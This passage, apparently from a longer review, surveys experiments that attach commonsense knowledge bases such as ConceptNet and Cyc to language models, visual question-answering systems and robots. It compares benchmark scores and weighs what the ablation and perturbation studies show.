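Some invented figures show what the graph might change. Suppose that, from the text alone, the program gives the wrong answer "mall" a score of 2.3 and the right answer "market" a score of 2.0. Suppose also that the last step adds a graph score of 0.2 for "mall" and 0.9 for "market". The totals are then 2.5 and 2.9, so the program switches to the right answer. If these were the only two answers, the probability it gives to "market" would rise from 43% to 60%.

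Adding a knowledge base to a language model can go wrong at every step. The program may fail to match a word, the piece of graph may lack the useful link, or the graph encoder may make poor use of it. The language model may also have known the answer already. In all four cases the score hardly changes, so the experimenter can't tell from the score which one occurred.

### Adding ConceptNet

OpenBookQA, the science test on which adding ConceptNet lowered a neural network's score, has 5,957 questions with four possible answers each. Each question starts from a science fact and usually needs an everyday fact as well. For example, to answer what happens as a car approaches at night, the reader has to combine the science fact that a light source looks brighter as it comes closer with the everyday fact that headlights are a light source. In *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov,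 Clark and colleagues (2018) examined 100 of the questions. Excluding the 21% that did not really depend on the science fact, they found that the questions needed an average of 1.16 additional facts. Most were simple facts about categories or properties, which they thought any knowledge base should be able to supply.

They then tested a neural network that had pretrained word embeddings but no pretrained language model. It scored about 50% on the test questions with no added facts and 55.8% with the science fact for each question. Adding facts from WordNet raised this to 56.3%, while adding volunteers' facts from ConceptNet lowered it to 53.7%. The program chose these facts by how similar their words were to those in the question and answers. The network scored 76.9% when given both the science fact and the everyday fact that the question's writer had in mind, compared with about 92% for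 people.

The loss from ConceptNet is only about ten questions out of 500, roughly the two points by which repeated runs of the same system typically varied. It is therefore doubtful that ConceptNet did any harm, but it clearly didn't help. The 21-point gain from the writer's own fact is far larger than that variation, and shows that even this simple network could use a written fact when it had the right one. The resulting 76.9% is somewhat inflated, however, since the person who wrote the fact already knew the answer. ConceptNet failed to help either because it lacked the right facts or because the program did not find them. Mihaylov and colleagues could not tell which, and suggested that ConceptNet might be a poor source for this task or that the program should have used only some of its relations.

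Chan and colleagues added ConceptNet to two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, using three different graph encoders. On CommonsenseQA, the graph raised BERT's score from 53.1% to between 56.5% and 57.5%, and RoBERTa's from 69.7% to between 71.4% and 73.1%. On OpenBookQA, RoBERTa scored 68.7% alone and 68.9%, 68.4% and 66.8% with the three encoders. On CODAH, another commonsense test, the graph barely changed RoBERTa's score, from 83.96% to 84.02%. ConceptNet therefore gave a reliable gain only on CommonsenseQA, whose questions came from ConceptNet, and the gain was smaller for RoBERTa, the stronger model.

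An average can hide questions on which the graph helps and others on which it does harm. To separate them, Chan and colleagues trained one system with the graph and one without, then compared the probabilities that the two gave to each answer:

$$s=\begin{cases}p_{\text{graph}}-p_{\text{no graph}} & \text{if the answer is right}\\ p_{\text{no graph}}-p_{\text{graph}} & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

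A positive s means the graph moved the program towards the right answer. In the invented example, "market" rises from 43% to 60%, so s is 0.17 and the graph counts as useful. A further network then learned to predict whether the graph would be useful for a new question, and to rely on it accordingly. In the best case, this and a similar method for picking out useful parts of the graph added 2.8 points on CommonsenseQA, 1.9 on OpenBookQA and 1.7 on CODAH, compared with the best system without them. On CommonsenseQA's official test questions, the method scored 75.9%, against 75.6% for an earlier entry with the same language model and graph encoder, a difference of three or four questions.

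They also measured how well a system would do if it always knew when to use the graph. With RoBERTa and one of the graph encoders, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 73.3% to 81.4%. This gain is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program needed the right answers to make the choice, and any two systems that make different mistakes would improve if combined this way.

### Training on questions made from the facts

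ConceptNet and similar sources helped most when the language model had not been trained on questions from the benchmark. Ilievski and colleagues tested how much 12 of their 13 kinds of knowledge helped RoBERTa. They turned triples from ConceptNet, ATOMIC, WordNet and two other sources into multiple-choice questions. For example, (car, UsedFor, driving) could become the start of a sentence about what a car is for, with "driving" as the right ending and two endings from other triples as the wrong ones. They trained RoBERTa on these questions, one kind of knowledge at a time, then tested it on CommonsenseQA.

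Before this training, RoBERTa answered 45.0% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. Training on all the kinds together raised its score to 66.2%, most of the way to the 72% or so it reaches after training on thousands of the benchmark's own questions. On Social IQA, which has three possible answers per question, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.0%.

Part of this gain could come from practice at multiple-choice questions, as with the "interface" explanation for the gains from training on ATOMIC 2020. Comparing kinds of knowledge partly tests that explanation, because all the generated questions had the same form. Questions about what things are used for raised the CommonsenseQA score to 67.4%, and questions about the order of events raised it to 67.3%. About 108,000 questions about words, such as their forms and derivations, raised it only to 49.9%, while a fifth as many questions about location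 raised it to 63.3%. If only the form of the questions mattered, the word questions should have raised the score at least as much as the location questions.

However, this control is imperfect because RoBERTa could already answer 90% of the questions about words before training, so it had few mistakes to learn from. Ilievski and colleagues conclude that language models learn such facts from ordinary text and gain more from facts they lack. The results fit this only loosely. The questions about uses gave the largest gain, but RoBERTa already answered 68% of them correctly before training, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

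The benchmarks also suited the facts, since each question in Social IQA corresponds to one of ATOMIC's relations and CommonsenseQA's questions began as ConceptNet triples. Ilievski and colleagues observe that knowledge bases had generally helped only where people knew in advance that the knowledge matched the task. Their result is strong evidence that written facts can substitute for missing practice questions when that match is known. But a builder who can't foresee the situations in which a program will be used doesn't know which facts to train it on.

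### Altering every link

If a program reasons with the facts in ConceptNet, it should do worse when they are false. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested this with BERT and two graph encoders, RN and MHGRN, both of which weigh up paths between the question's concepts and the answer's. They trained each system with the real ConceptNet, froze its weights and then changed the whole graph. They did this in five ways:

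- They swapped the relations of randomly chosen pairs of links, so that (child, AtLocation, classroom) might become (child, UsedFor, classroom).
- They gave each link the relation that made it least plausible, according to the triple-scoring model that Li and colleagues had built to complete ConceptNet.
- They kept the first concept and the relation of each link but connected it to a concept that had not been its neighbour.
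- They deleted every link in the graph except ten.
- They trained a program to choose new relations, rewarding it for making the links implausible while keeping the system's answers right.

| State of ConceptNet at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System trained without a graph | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
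| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Links reconnected | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Relations chosen by the trained program | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

Raman and colleagues conclude that drastically corrupting the knowledge graph can leave a system's performance intact, and that these systems don't use the graph as a person would. The OpenBookQA results support this. No change lowered the score by more than one point, and the systems did as well with ten links as with all of ConceptNet.

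The CommonsenseQA results fit the conclusion less well. All four simple changes eliminated the graph's entire contribution. Only the trained program's changes preserved some of it, a little over half, and that program was searching for alterations that did no harm. Its success proves that these systems can still benefit from a largely nonsensical graph, though most of the nonsensical graphs did not help them.

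The lower scores on CommonsenseQA do not prove that the systems understood the links either. Because the weights were frozen, the altered graph contained patterns of links that were absent from each system's training, and this alone could have lowered its score. Training a new system on the scrambled graph would be a better test. If it did as well as one trained on the real ConceptNet, the truth of the facts could not matter much.

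It is unclear how much the original graph contributed on OpenBookQA. Raman and colleagues also replaced the graph encoder's output with zeros, so the rest of the system received no information from the graph. RN then scored 64.8% and MHGRN 66.4%, still above the 62.0% of the system trained without a graph. More than half of the apparent gain therefore remained without the graph's information. The extra network may have affected how BERT learned during training, or the scores may have differed by chance, since five points on this test is 25 questions.

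Attention scores, which record how heavily a system weighs each path, can look like an explanation of its answer. To check whether they make sense to people, the team took questions that MHGRN had answered correctly and showed three raters the path it had weighted most heavily for each answer. In one question, James chose not to print some cards because he wanted to be more personal. The path from ConceptNet sensibly linked "print" to "handwritten" as its opposite. After the trained program altered the graph, the path linked the two words with the claim that "print" did not desire "handwritten", and MHGRN still chose the right answer.

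Even with the original graph, most paths did not help the raters. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths for CommonsenseQA averaged 0.36 for making sense and 0.08 for relevance to the question. With the altered graph, the averages were 0.35 and 0.12. The raters agreed only slightly, so small differences mean little, but the low scores matter to anyone who hopes a knowledge graph will make a neural network's answers easy to check. Cyc's chain of rules is the reasoning that produced its answer, whereas a highly weighted path in these systems is only one of many influences on an answer's score.

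### Counting links

The simple counting network that beat the elaborate graph encoders came out of an attempt to find which parts of those encoders were unnecessary. For *GNN is a Counter?*, Kuan Wang's team retrained KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a method that removes unneeded weights, and accuracy did not fall. In all three systems, the method removed nearly all the weights that process concept embeddings. Most of the weights left in QA-GNN's input layers handled the types of the links and of the concepts they connect, such as whether a concept came from the question or the answer.

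Wang's team therefore built an encoder that receives only these types. It assigns each link a number between 0 and 1 and adds the numbers up. In a slightly simplified form, the score of an answer is

$$\rho(q,a)=\text{text score}(q,a)+\sum_{(i,r,j)\in G} w(r,\,t_i,\,t_j)$$

where r is the relation, tᵢ and tⱼ are the types of the two concepts, and w is the number the encoder has learned for that combination. In the full version the encoder adds twice, so that a link also carries forward the total from the links before it. For the question about the merchant, suppose that w is 0.7 for AtLocation and 0.2 for RelatedTo. If "market" has an AtLocation link with "produce" and a RelatedTo link with "merchant", its graph score is 0.9. If "mall" has only a RelatedTo link with "merchant", its score is 0.2.

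The encoder has about 3,000 adjustable weights, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's. Wang's team tested it with RoBERTa on a part of CommonsenseQA set aside for such comparisons.

| Graph encoder attached to RoBERTa | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|
| None | 68.7% |
| RGCN | 68.4% |
| KagNet | 69.0% |
| RN | 69.1% |
| MHGRN | 71.1% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% |
| Plain count of each type of link | 74.1% |
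| Adding learned numbers | 74.5% |

On the official test questions, the new encoder and QA-GNN were almost level, at 76.2% and 76.1%.

The encoder that adds learned numbers never receives the names of the concepts, so it treats a link between vegetables and a market the same as one between prisoners and a jail, because both have the relation AtLocation. It also gives the same score with or without the word "not" in the question, provided the matched concepts are the same. *QA-GNN* presents better handling of negation as an advantage of reasoning over the text and the graph together. That may be true of some questions, but it can't have contributed much to the overall score if an encoder that ignores negation does as well.

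On CommonsenseQA, counting may work partly because the wrong answers workers made up have few links in ConceptNet. This can't explain the result on OpenBookQA, where the new encoder raised RoBERTa's score from 64.8% to 70.3%. However, Chan's team measured RoBERTa without a graph at 68.7% on the same benchmark. These two measurements of the same language model differ by nearly four points, which is more than many of the gains researchers have credited to graph encoders.

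The table also shows why it is hard to judge a knowledge base by attaching it to a language model. Every system in it used ConceptNet and RoBERTa, and only the connection between them differed. With RGCN, ConceptNet seems to lower the score slightly, while with the counting encoder it seems to raise it by nearly six points. A researcher who had tried only RGCN could easily have blamed the facts. A researcher could also wrongly credit the facts for a high score, which does not show that the program applied any particular fact. Telling poor knowledge from a poor connection would take experiments that vary the facts and the connection separately, and most of the published comparisons vary only one.

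### Facts written by a language model

A language model can also supply the facts, which avoids matching the question's words to entries in a graph. COMET does this after training on a knowledge base, but a large model needs no such training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, gave GPT-3 five examples of a question with a helpful statement, such as that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird. They then asked it for 20 statements about each new question. A second language model answered the question once without any statement and once with each of them in front of it. For each answer, the program kept the highest probability from any of these attempts:

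$$p(a\mid q,K)\;\propto\;\max_{0\le m\le M}\; p(a\mid k_m,q)$$

Here K is the set of M statements, k_m is the m-th statement and m = 0 stands for the question alone. The program then chose the answer with the largest value. For example, the second model at first accepted the claim that golfers try to get more points than their opponents, but rejected it when given the statement that the player with the lowest score wins.

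On NumerSense, a test of everyday numbers such as how many legs a bird has, the second model scored 64.1% without help, 65.1% with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and GenericsKB (a collection of general statements), and 72.5% with GPT-3's statements. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, a model with extra training for the task scored 70.2% without help, 73.0% with GPT-3's statements, and 73.3% with extracts from Google searches.

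The retrieved facts helped much more than GPT-3's statements on QASC, a science test in which each question comes with the facts its writer combined to make it. A model trained for the task scored 90.1% on the practice questions with these facts, 84.0% with GPT-3's statements and 81.8% with neither. As on OpenBookQA, the right fact helped a lot when someone had already found it. Liu and colleagues conclude that generated statements are most valuable where no suitable knowledge base exists.

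This study shows that added facts of any kind help less as the model improves at the task. A model with no extra training gained between 7 and 10 points from GPT-3's statements. A model trained on CommonsenseQA gained 0.16 points (from 85.18% to 85.34%) and did slightly better with random sentences (85.42%). None of the retrieved facts came from ConceptNet, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-3 is a better source than a commonsense knowledge base.

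Irrelevant facts also cause trouble for larger models, as facts from ConceptNet did on OpenBookQA. *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) used pairs of sentences, where a model has to decide whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the first describes a woman with a very big grin and the second states that she has been shot, it helps to know that people who have been shot don't usually grin. Two models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and gpt-oss with 120 billion, wrote one such statement for each pair, and the paper compared their judgements with and without it.

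| Model and test | No statement | Statement always added | Statement added only when rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Always adding the statement helped in two cases and hurt in two. Statements did the most harm when the first sentence neither supported nor contradicted the second. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman helping a girl with an experiment, and the second calls them mother and child. Given the statement that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, the model wrongly judged that the first sentence supported the second. The statement is true of mothers, but it doesn't show that this woman is the girl's mother.

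Adding a statement only when it was helpful raised all four scores by between 3.9 and 8.5 points. But the program relied on ratings from a third model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had seen the correct judgement for each pair. The gains are therefore an upper limit, like the one Chan's team found by using the right answers to decide when to consult ConceptNet. Jayaweera and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are not normally available. They also describe a 2024 system that used ConceptNet for the same kind of task and needed people to mark the important words in each pair.

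## Tests with images and robots

The questions in those experiments were already in words, so a program could at least try to match them to entries in a knowledge base. Photographs and robot sensor readings contain no words. Davis and Marcus think that computer vision and planning need everyday knowledge as much as reading does. Anyone who sees a six-foot person holding a two-foot person, and hears that they are father and son, knows which is which. A knowledge base could easily contain the fact that parents are bigger than their small children, but to use it, a program has to find the two people in the picture and work out their heights.

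### Cyc's photograph search

In the mid-1990s the Cyc team built a pilot program that searched a collection of photographs (Whitten, 1996, *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0*). Cyc could find a picture from a user's description even if the description shared no words with the caption. In one example, a request for strong and adventurous people returned a man climbing a rock face, because Cyc had the facts that rock climbing takes strength and an adventurous disposition. In the same way, rules about a parent watching a child's first step could help find a picture of someone smiling.

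Cyc's inference engine compared the request with captions that people had written, and did not examine the photographs themselves. The search is therefore good evidence that coded rules can connect two descriptions of the same thing, which matching words cannot do, but it did not test whether they can connect a description to a picture. If a caption read "man on a rock face" and did not mention that his rope had snapped, Cyc could not return the photograph to someone looking for people in danger. Lenat hoped to extend the method to email, with Cyc drafting a caption for each message and the user correcting it.

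Relying on captions was sensible at the time. Rowe and Frew also used them to search a large picture library in *Automatic Classification of Objects in Captioned Depictive Photographs for Retrieval*. They report that neither matching shapes to templates nor full image understanding worked well on natural photographs, because an object's appearance varies so much with lighting and perspective.

Cyc's connections to the outside world remained textual long afterwards. Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, an overview by Cycorp's staff, include a diagram of Cyc's sources: databases, web pages, other text, other knowledge bases and the people who enter knowledge. It shows no camera or other sensor. They also tell the story of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that someone consulted about a 1969 Chevrolet. The user reported reddish-brown spots on the body, with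 no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnosed measles. Panton and colleagues blame a lack of common sense, such as the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases. But that fact would have helped only if the program had some way to detect that the user was describing a car.

ConceptNet had a more direct use in image search. If a user searches for a chef and the program has no chef detector, it can follow ConceptNet's links from "chef" to "person", "dish" and "kitchen", which it can detect, and look for those instead. The method needed another source of data to work well, because many of ConceptNet's links do not correspond to anything visible.

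### Looking up facts about a picture

In visual question answering, a program answers a question about an image. Many early questions, such as how many giraffes are in the picture, required no outside knowledge. A 2015 test called KB-VQA included questions that did, but it had only 700 images, and the people writing its questions had to follow 23 fixed templates.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *FVQA*, built a larger test around written facts. They ran detectors for objects, scenes and actions over 2,190 photographs, then collected facts about everything the detectors could name from ConceptNet, WebChild and DBpedia. *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering* (2024) puts the total at 193,449 facts about 580 visual concepts. Volunteers picked something in a photograph, chose one of the facts about it, and wrote a question that needed both the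 photograph and the fact. About 80% of the resulting 5,826 questions rest on a fact from ConceptNet.

One photograph has a cat and a dog in it, and the question is "Which animal in this image is able to climb trees?" Wang and colleagues' program answers it as follows:

1. Detectors label the image, and the program records that it contains a cat and a dog.
2. A small neural network reads the question and assigns it to one of 32 types. Here the type is a question about an object in the image, with the relation CapableOf, whose answer is the object itself.
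3. The program looks up everything that the objects in the image are capable of. It finds that dogs can play frisbee, and that cats can chase rats and climb trees.
4. It compares the words of each fact with the keywords of the question, "climb" and "trees".
5. It picks the fact that matches best and answers "cat".

The match in the fourth step is the number of words that the fact and the question share, divided by the number of different words in the two together:

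$$s=\frac{|W_{\text{fact}}\cap W_{\text{question}}|}{|W_{\text{fact}}\cup W_{\text{question}}|}$$

After the program reduces "climbing" to "climb", the fact about climbing trees scores 1, and the other two score 0. If the question had asked which animal might reach a bird's nest, all three facts would have scored 0.

The program answered 56.9% of the test questions correctly. The best neural network without a knowledge base scored 43.1%, although it had extra training on a larger set of visual questions. People, who could consult books and the web, scored only 78.0%, partly because the marking required the exact word and so counted "cooking" as wrong if the expected answer was "preparing food". The program is one of the clearest successes in combining coded facts with images, and it can show which fact it used. However, it found the fact chosen by the question's writer only 41% of the time,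 so it must have used some other fact to answer at least 16% of the questions correctly.

The program was right 66.3% of the time when the answer was something visible in the photograph, like the cat, but 12.4% of the time when the answer was in the knowledge base and not in the photograph. An example of the second kind is the question of what the red object on the ground is for, where the object is a fire hydrant and the answer is firefighting. A robot would often need answers like this, and they are harder to find because the program has to choose among the many facts attached to a hydrant instead of among two or three visible things. According to *Seeing is Knowing! Fact-based Visual Question Answering using Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020), about 82% of FVQA's answers are visible in the photograph, so the overall score mostly reflects the easier task.

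Wang and colleagues traced the failures to detectors that missed the relevant object, to misread questions and to the choice of the wrong fact. Telling the program the correct type for every question raised its score only to 63.6%, so most of the errors came from the other steps. *Straight to the Facts* (2018) replaces word matching with a network that learns to place facts and image-question pairs in the same space and looks for facts near each pair, so the wording of the question matters less. The test's design still guarantees that the knowledge base contains the fact each question needs, as CommonsenseQA's design largely did for text.

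### Questions written without a knowledge base

*OK-VQA* (Marino, Rastegari and colleagues, 2019) removed this guarantee. The team showed crowdworkers a photograph and asked for a question that would fool a "smart robot" and required outside knowledge. The workers had no list of facts to choose from. For a photograph containing a teddy bear, one worker asked which American president is associated with the toy. The team kept 14,055 of the 86,700 questions, after discarding those that needed no outside knowledge and limiting how often any one answer could appear. Without that limit, a program could have done well on questions about the season by answering "winter" whenever a photograph showed snow.

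Each question has answers from five people. A program gets full credit if at least two of them gave its answer, and partial credit if only one did. In 2019 a strong neural network scored 26.4%, while the best systems scored about 72% on ordinary visual questions. A second program searched Wikipedia using words from the question combined with labels for the image. Adding the sentences it found raised the network's score to 27.8%. The search program scored 5.3% by itself.

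OK-VQA is a fairer test of whether coded facts carry over to questions that the people who coded them did not foresee. However, it tests more than common sense, because it also includes questions about presidents, brands and chromosomes, and a commonsense knowledge base would not be expected to cover topics such as Theodore Roosevelt's hunting trips.

Marino, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *KRISP*, combined a knowledge graph with a pretrained language model. They drew the graph from DBpedia, ConceptNet, a collection of image descriptions and a list of the parts of things. Together these sources contained millions of links. The researchers kept only the roughly 36,000 that joined concepts found in the training questions and answers or recognisable by detectors.

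Each concept in the graph has its own node. For a given photograph and question, the node for "sheep" receives a 1 if the word is in the question and a 0 if it isn't. It also receives four numbers for how confident the image detectors are that a sheep is present, the word's embedding, and a summary of the question and image from a network built on BERT. The nodes then pass numbers along their links, with different weights for each relation. If the question about a photograph of a sheep is "What is a female one of these called?", the word "sheep" doesn't appear in it, but the detectors' confidence activates the node, and a link can lead from there to "ewe".

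Every node that is a possible answer then gets a score:

$$y_i=\sigma(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{v})$$

Here **u**ᵢ is a list of numbers computed from node i, **v** is a list computed from the BERT network's summary, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The BERT network also scores the possible answers by itself, and KRISP gives the answer with the highest score in either set. Marino and colleagues then removed parts of the system and retrained it.

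| Version of KRISP | Score on OK-VQA |
|---|---|
| Complete | 32.3% |
| Links in the graph connected at random | 30.2% |
| No graph | 29.3% |
| Graph, but BERT not pretrained on text | 26.3% |
| No graph, and BERT not pretrained | 21.8% |

The version with random links is the control that was missing when researchers scrambled ConceptNet in text systems, because here the network could learn from the scrambled graph. It still scored about two points lower than the complete system, so the links themselves contributed something beyond the extra network. This is better evidence than most text experiments provide. The effect is small, though, and pretraining on text added six points to the system with the graph.

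The graph also helped less as the rest of the system improved. It added 4.5 points without pretraining and 3.0 with it. After further training on ordinary visual questions, the network scored 37.1% without the graph and 38.9% with it. The complete system gave 780 different correct answers, compared with 719 for the version without the graph, which is modest evidence that the graph helps with rare answers.

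Some of KRISP's errors resemble those that occur with text. In one photograph, it identified a woman in the navy as a marine. Marino and colleagues suspect that facts about navy as a colour and a fashion caused the error, which would make it another case of mixed-up word senses.

### Describing the picture to a language model

Yang, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA*, used GPT-3 instead of a knowledge base to answer questions about images. GPT-3 could not accept images, so their system, PICa, had another program write a caption. It then gave GPT-3 the caption, the question and 16 examples of other questions with their answers. For a photograph of people with umbrellas in a snowy car park, the system had to give the warmest temperature at which this weather can happen. The caption mentioned snow, and GPT-3 answered "32 degrees".

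Their comparison with earlier systems lists the source of each one's outside knowledge.

| System | Source of outside knowledge | Score on OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAN+AN | Wikipedia | 27.8% |
| ConceptBERT | ConceptNet | 33.7% |
| ViLBERT | none | 35.2% |
| KRISP | Wikipedia facts and ConceptNet | 38.9% |
| MAVEx | Wikipedia, ConceptNet and Google Images | 39.4% |
| PICa | GPT-3 | 48.0% |

Like Cyc's photograph search, PICa has a reasoning program work from a caption, but in PICa a program wrote the caption and nobody wrote the rules. It outscored systems trained on all 9,009 of the benchmark's training questions, although it searched those questions for its 16 examples. GPT-3 was also more than a thousand times larger than KRISP, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge base. Nobody in this comparison gave GPT-3 the facts from ConceptNet.

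Yang and colleagues also measured how much the image contributed. With no caption, GPT-3 scored 30.1%, better than some earlier systems that had the photograph, so a good part of the benchmark can be answered by guessing from the question. One machine-written caption raised the score to 46.9%, one human caption to 48.7%, and five human captions to 53.3%. By 2021 a program could write a caption nearly as useful as one person's. Five people's captions together included more of the details that a question might need.

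Later models process the image directly instead of reasoning from a caption. In 2022 DeepMind's Flamingo scored 57.8% on OK-VQA and Google's PaLI scored 64.5%, both without a commonsense knowledge base. Developers now also train models on such questions, so a new model's score partly reflects that training. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) treats OK-VQA and its larger successor, A-OKVQA, as tests of whether these models can combine what they see with what they know, for example to explain why people are wearing helmets.

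### Robots with knowledge bases

A robot has to perceive its surroundings for itself. The most serious attempt to give a robot a knowledge base was KnowRob, which Moritz Tenorth and Michael Beetz began at the Technical University of Munich around 2009. They took the upper levels of its vocabulary from OpenCyc, added facts about household objects and actions, and connected the symbols to the robot's own data.

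KnowRob's main idea was to leave many facts unwritten until the robot needed them. If its planning program asks whether the mug is on the table, KnowRob does not search for a stored assertion. It runs a small calculation on the positions that the robot's cameras have most recently measured. In simplified form, the rule is

$$\text{on}(a,b)\iff |z_{\text{bottom}}(a)-z_{\text{top}}(b)|<\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ (x_a,y_a)\in\text{outline}(b)$$

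where z is height, x and y give the position of the object's centre seen from above, and ε is a small tolerance. If the table top is 72.0 centimetres high, the bottom of the mug is at 72.6 and ε is 2 centimetres, the mug counts as being on the table, provided that its centre is within the table's edges. The answer can't go out of date in the way a stored one can, which meets part of Brooks's objection to keeping a model of the world. The measurements also remain available, so the program can return to them if "on" turns out to be too crude.

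In 2011 Beetz's group had two robots make pancakes together, following instructions the group had adapted from a website. One robot fetched the mix from the fridge, and the other poured it and turned the pancakes. The knowledge base KnowRob could fill in what such instructions leave out, for instance that opened pancake mix is likely to be in the fridge. The demonstration shows that symbols can guide a real robot through a job of several steps. But the group did not compare the robots' performance with and without KnowRob, and the engineers had prepared the kitchen, the objects and the recipe, so it is unclear how much the knowledge base added. KnowRob also relied on separate perception programs to recognise objects such as the spatula.

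RoboBrain, which Ashutosh Saxena's group at Cornell University announced in 2014 with colleagues at other universities, linked symbols to the senses differently, through a knowledge graph whose nodes could be images, three-dimensional scans or recorded movements as well as words. The node for a mug could be linked to pictures of mugs, a map of where to grip one, and a path for moving a full one without spilling it. The first version had about 44,000 nodes and 98,000 links, drawn from the web, existing databases and robots' own experience. People and robots could also report errors, which lowered the system's confidence in those items.

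This design addresses Harnad's complaint about dictionaries more directly than anything in Cyc, since some of its links connect words to things other than words, such as pictures. The group used the graph in separate, fairly narrow demonstrations to help robots interpret spoken instructions and choose how to move around people and objects. A graph of 44,000 nodes is tiny for the purpose. A stored picture of one mug helps with another only if a learned program can recognise the resemblance, and RoboBrain depended on neural networks for that step.

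### Robots with language models

Language models took over much of the role that KnowRob's builders had planned for a knowledge base. In 2022 Google's SayCan used one to choose among several hundred short actions that a robot had already learned, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. The language model estimates how useful each action k would be for carrying out the instruction. A separate network, trained on the robot's experience, estimates from the camera image how likely the action is to succeed. SayCan multiplies the two:

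$$\text{score}(k)=p_{\text{useful}}(k\mid\text{instruction})\times p_{\text{success}}(k\mid\text{image})$$

Suppose someone reports a spilled drink to the robot. In this invented example, the language model gives 0.5 to finding a vacuum cleaner and 0.3 to finding a sponge. The second network puts the robot's chance of finding a vacuum cleaner in this kitchen at 0.05 and its chance of finding a sponge at 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers for each object gives 0.025 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot goes for the sponge. Both numbers are needed because the language model has no input from the kitchen and the second network has no information about spills.

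Over 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of actions 84% of the time, and the robot completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen the figures were 81% and 60%, so the everyday knowledge carried over much better than the handling of objects. This test was much broader than the one with pancakes, but the robot could still only choose from a fixed list of actions. If none of them involved taking pencils out of a mug, the robot could not do it, whatever the system knew about mugs.

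Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, has no such list. It was first trained on images and text from the web, then trained further to write robot movements as text. Each movement is a short string of whole numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper and how tightly to close it. Because the same network handles pictures, words and movements, no label has to be matched to an entry in a knowledge base.

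RT-2 succeeded in 62% of trials with objects, backgrounds and surroundings that were absent from its robot training data, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which was trained on much less web data. When asked which object could serve as an improvised hammer, it picked up a rock. No robot in its training data had used a rock that way, so the connection must have come from the web data. RT-2 learned no new kinds of movement from the web, but applied the movements it already had to new things, which falls some way short of the skill Dreyfus had in mind.

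### What infants know

The American defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called Machine Common Sense in 2018. One part dealt with answering questions in words and about images. Another aimed to build systems that learn from experience what infants learn in their first 18 months about objects, places and other people's goals. Infants can't read or answer questions, so this part tested common sense without language, which neither Cyc nor the text benchmarks had done.

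The tests came from developmental psychology. Infants a few months old tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. In a typical computer version, a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen drops. The ball is there in one video and gone in the other. The system passes if it rates the possible video as more plausible, so guessing gives 50%. Because the videos are otherwise identical, a system can't pass by reacting to how unusual the objects look.

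Some of the research concerned goals. Infants who see someone repeatedly reach for a toy expect the person to keep reaching for the toy after it moves, rather than for its old spot. In 2021 a team at New York University built a set of such tests, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and found that the neural networks they tried did not share the infants' expectations. Those networks were small and were trained on simple animations.

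More recent results on physical events are mixed. In 2025, researchers at Meta reported that V-JEPA, a network trained to predict missing parts of ordinary videos, picked the possible event 98% of the time on an established test called IntPhys, while large models that combine language and images did little better than chance. Nobody had programmed V-JEPA with the rule that objects persist, so this is strong evidence that a system can learn some infant-like physics by watching. But on IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complicated scenes that Meta published a few months later, most models scored near 50%, while people were almost always right.

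### What learned links still get wrong

Other tests from 2025 showed similar gaps in models that answer questions about images and video. PhysBench has about 10,000 questions about things like which object is heavier, how objects are arranged and what will happen next. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the comparison, answered about half correctly, while people answered about 96% correctly. Physics-IQ, a test of programs that generate video, showed that how realistic a video looked had little to do with whether the events in it obeyed physical laws.

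Researchers edited pictures so that, for example, a dog had five legs or a famous sports logo had an extra stripe, and asked leading vision-language models to count the legs or stripes. The models were almost perfect on the originals but right only about 17% of the time on the altered pictures, where they usually gave the normal number. In these errors, correct general knowledge overrode what was in the image. The mistake resembles pouring tea over the pencils in the mug, except that the model had the extra leg in its input and still gave the usual number.

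Robot models also proved fragile. LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects, and several models trained on images, language and movements succeed in more than 90% of them. Two groups changed the tasks in late 2025. In one study, success fell to zero when the objects were replaced or moved, or when the instructions or surroundings changed. In the other, modest changes such as a different camera angle cut success from 95% to below 30%, and some models behaved much the same when the instruction changed. The models seem to have learned particular sequences of movement for particular scenes, which is close to what McCarthy meant by brittleness.

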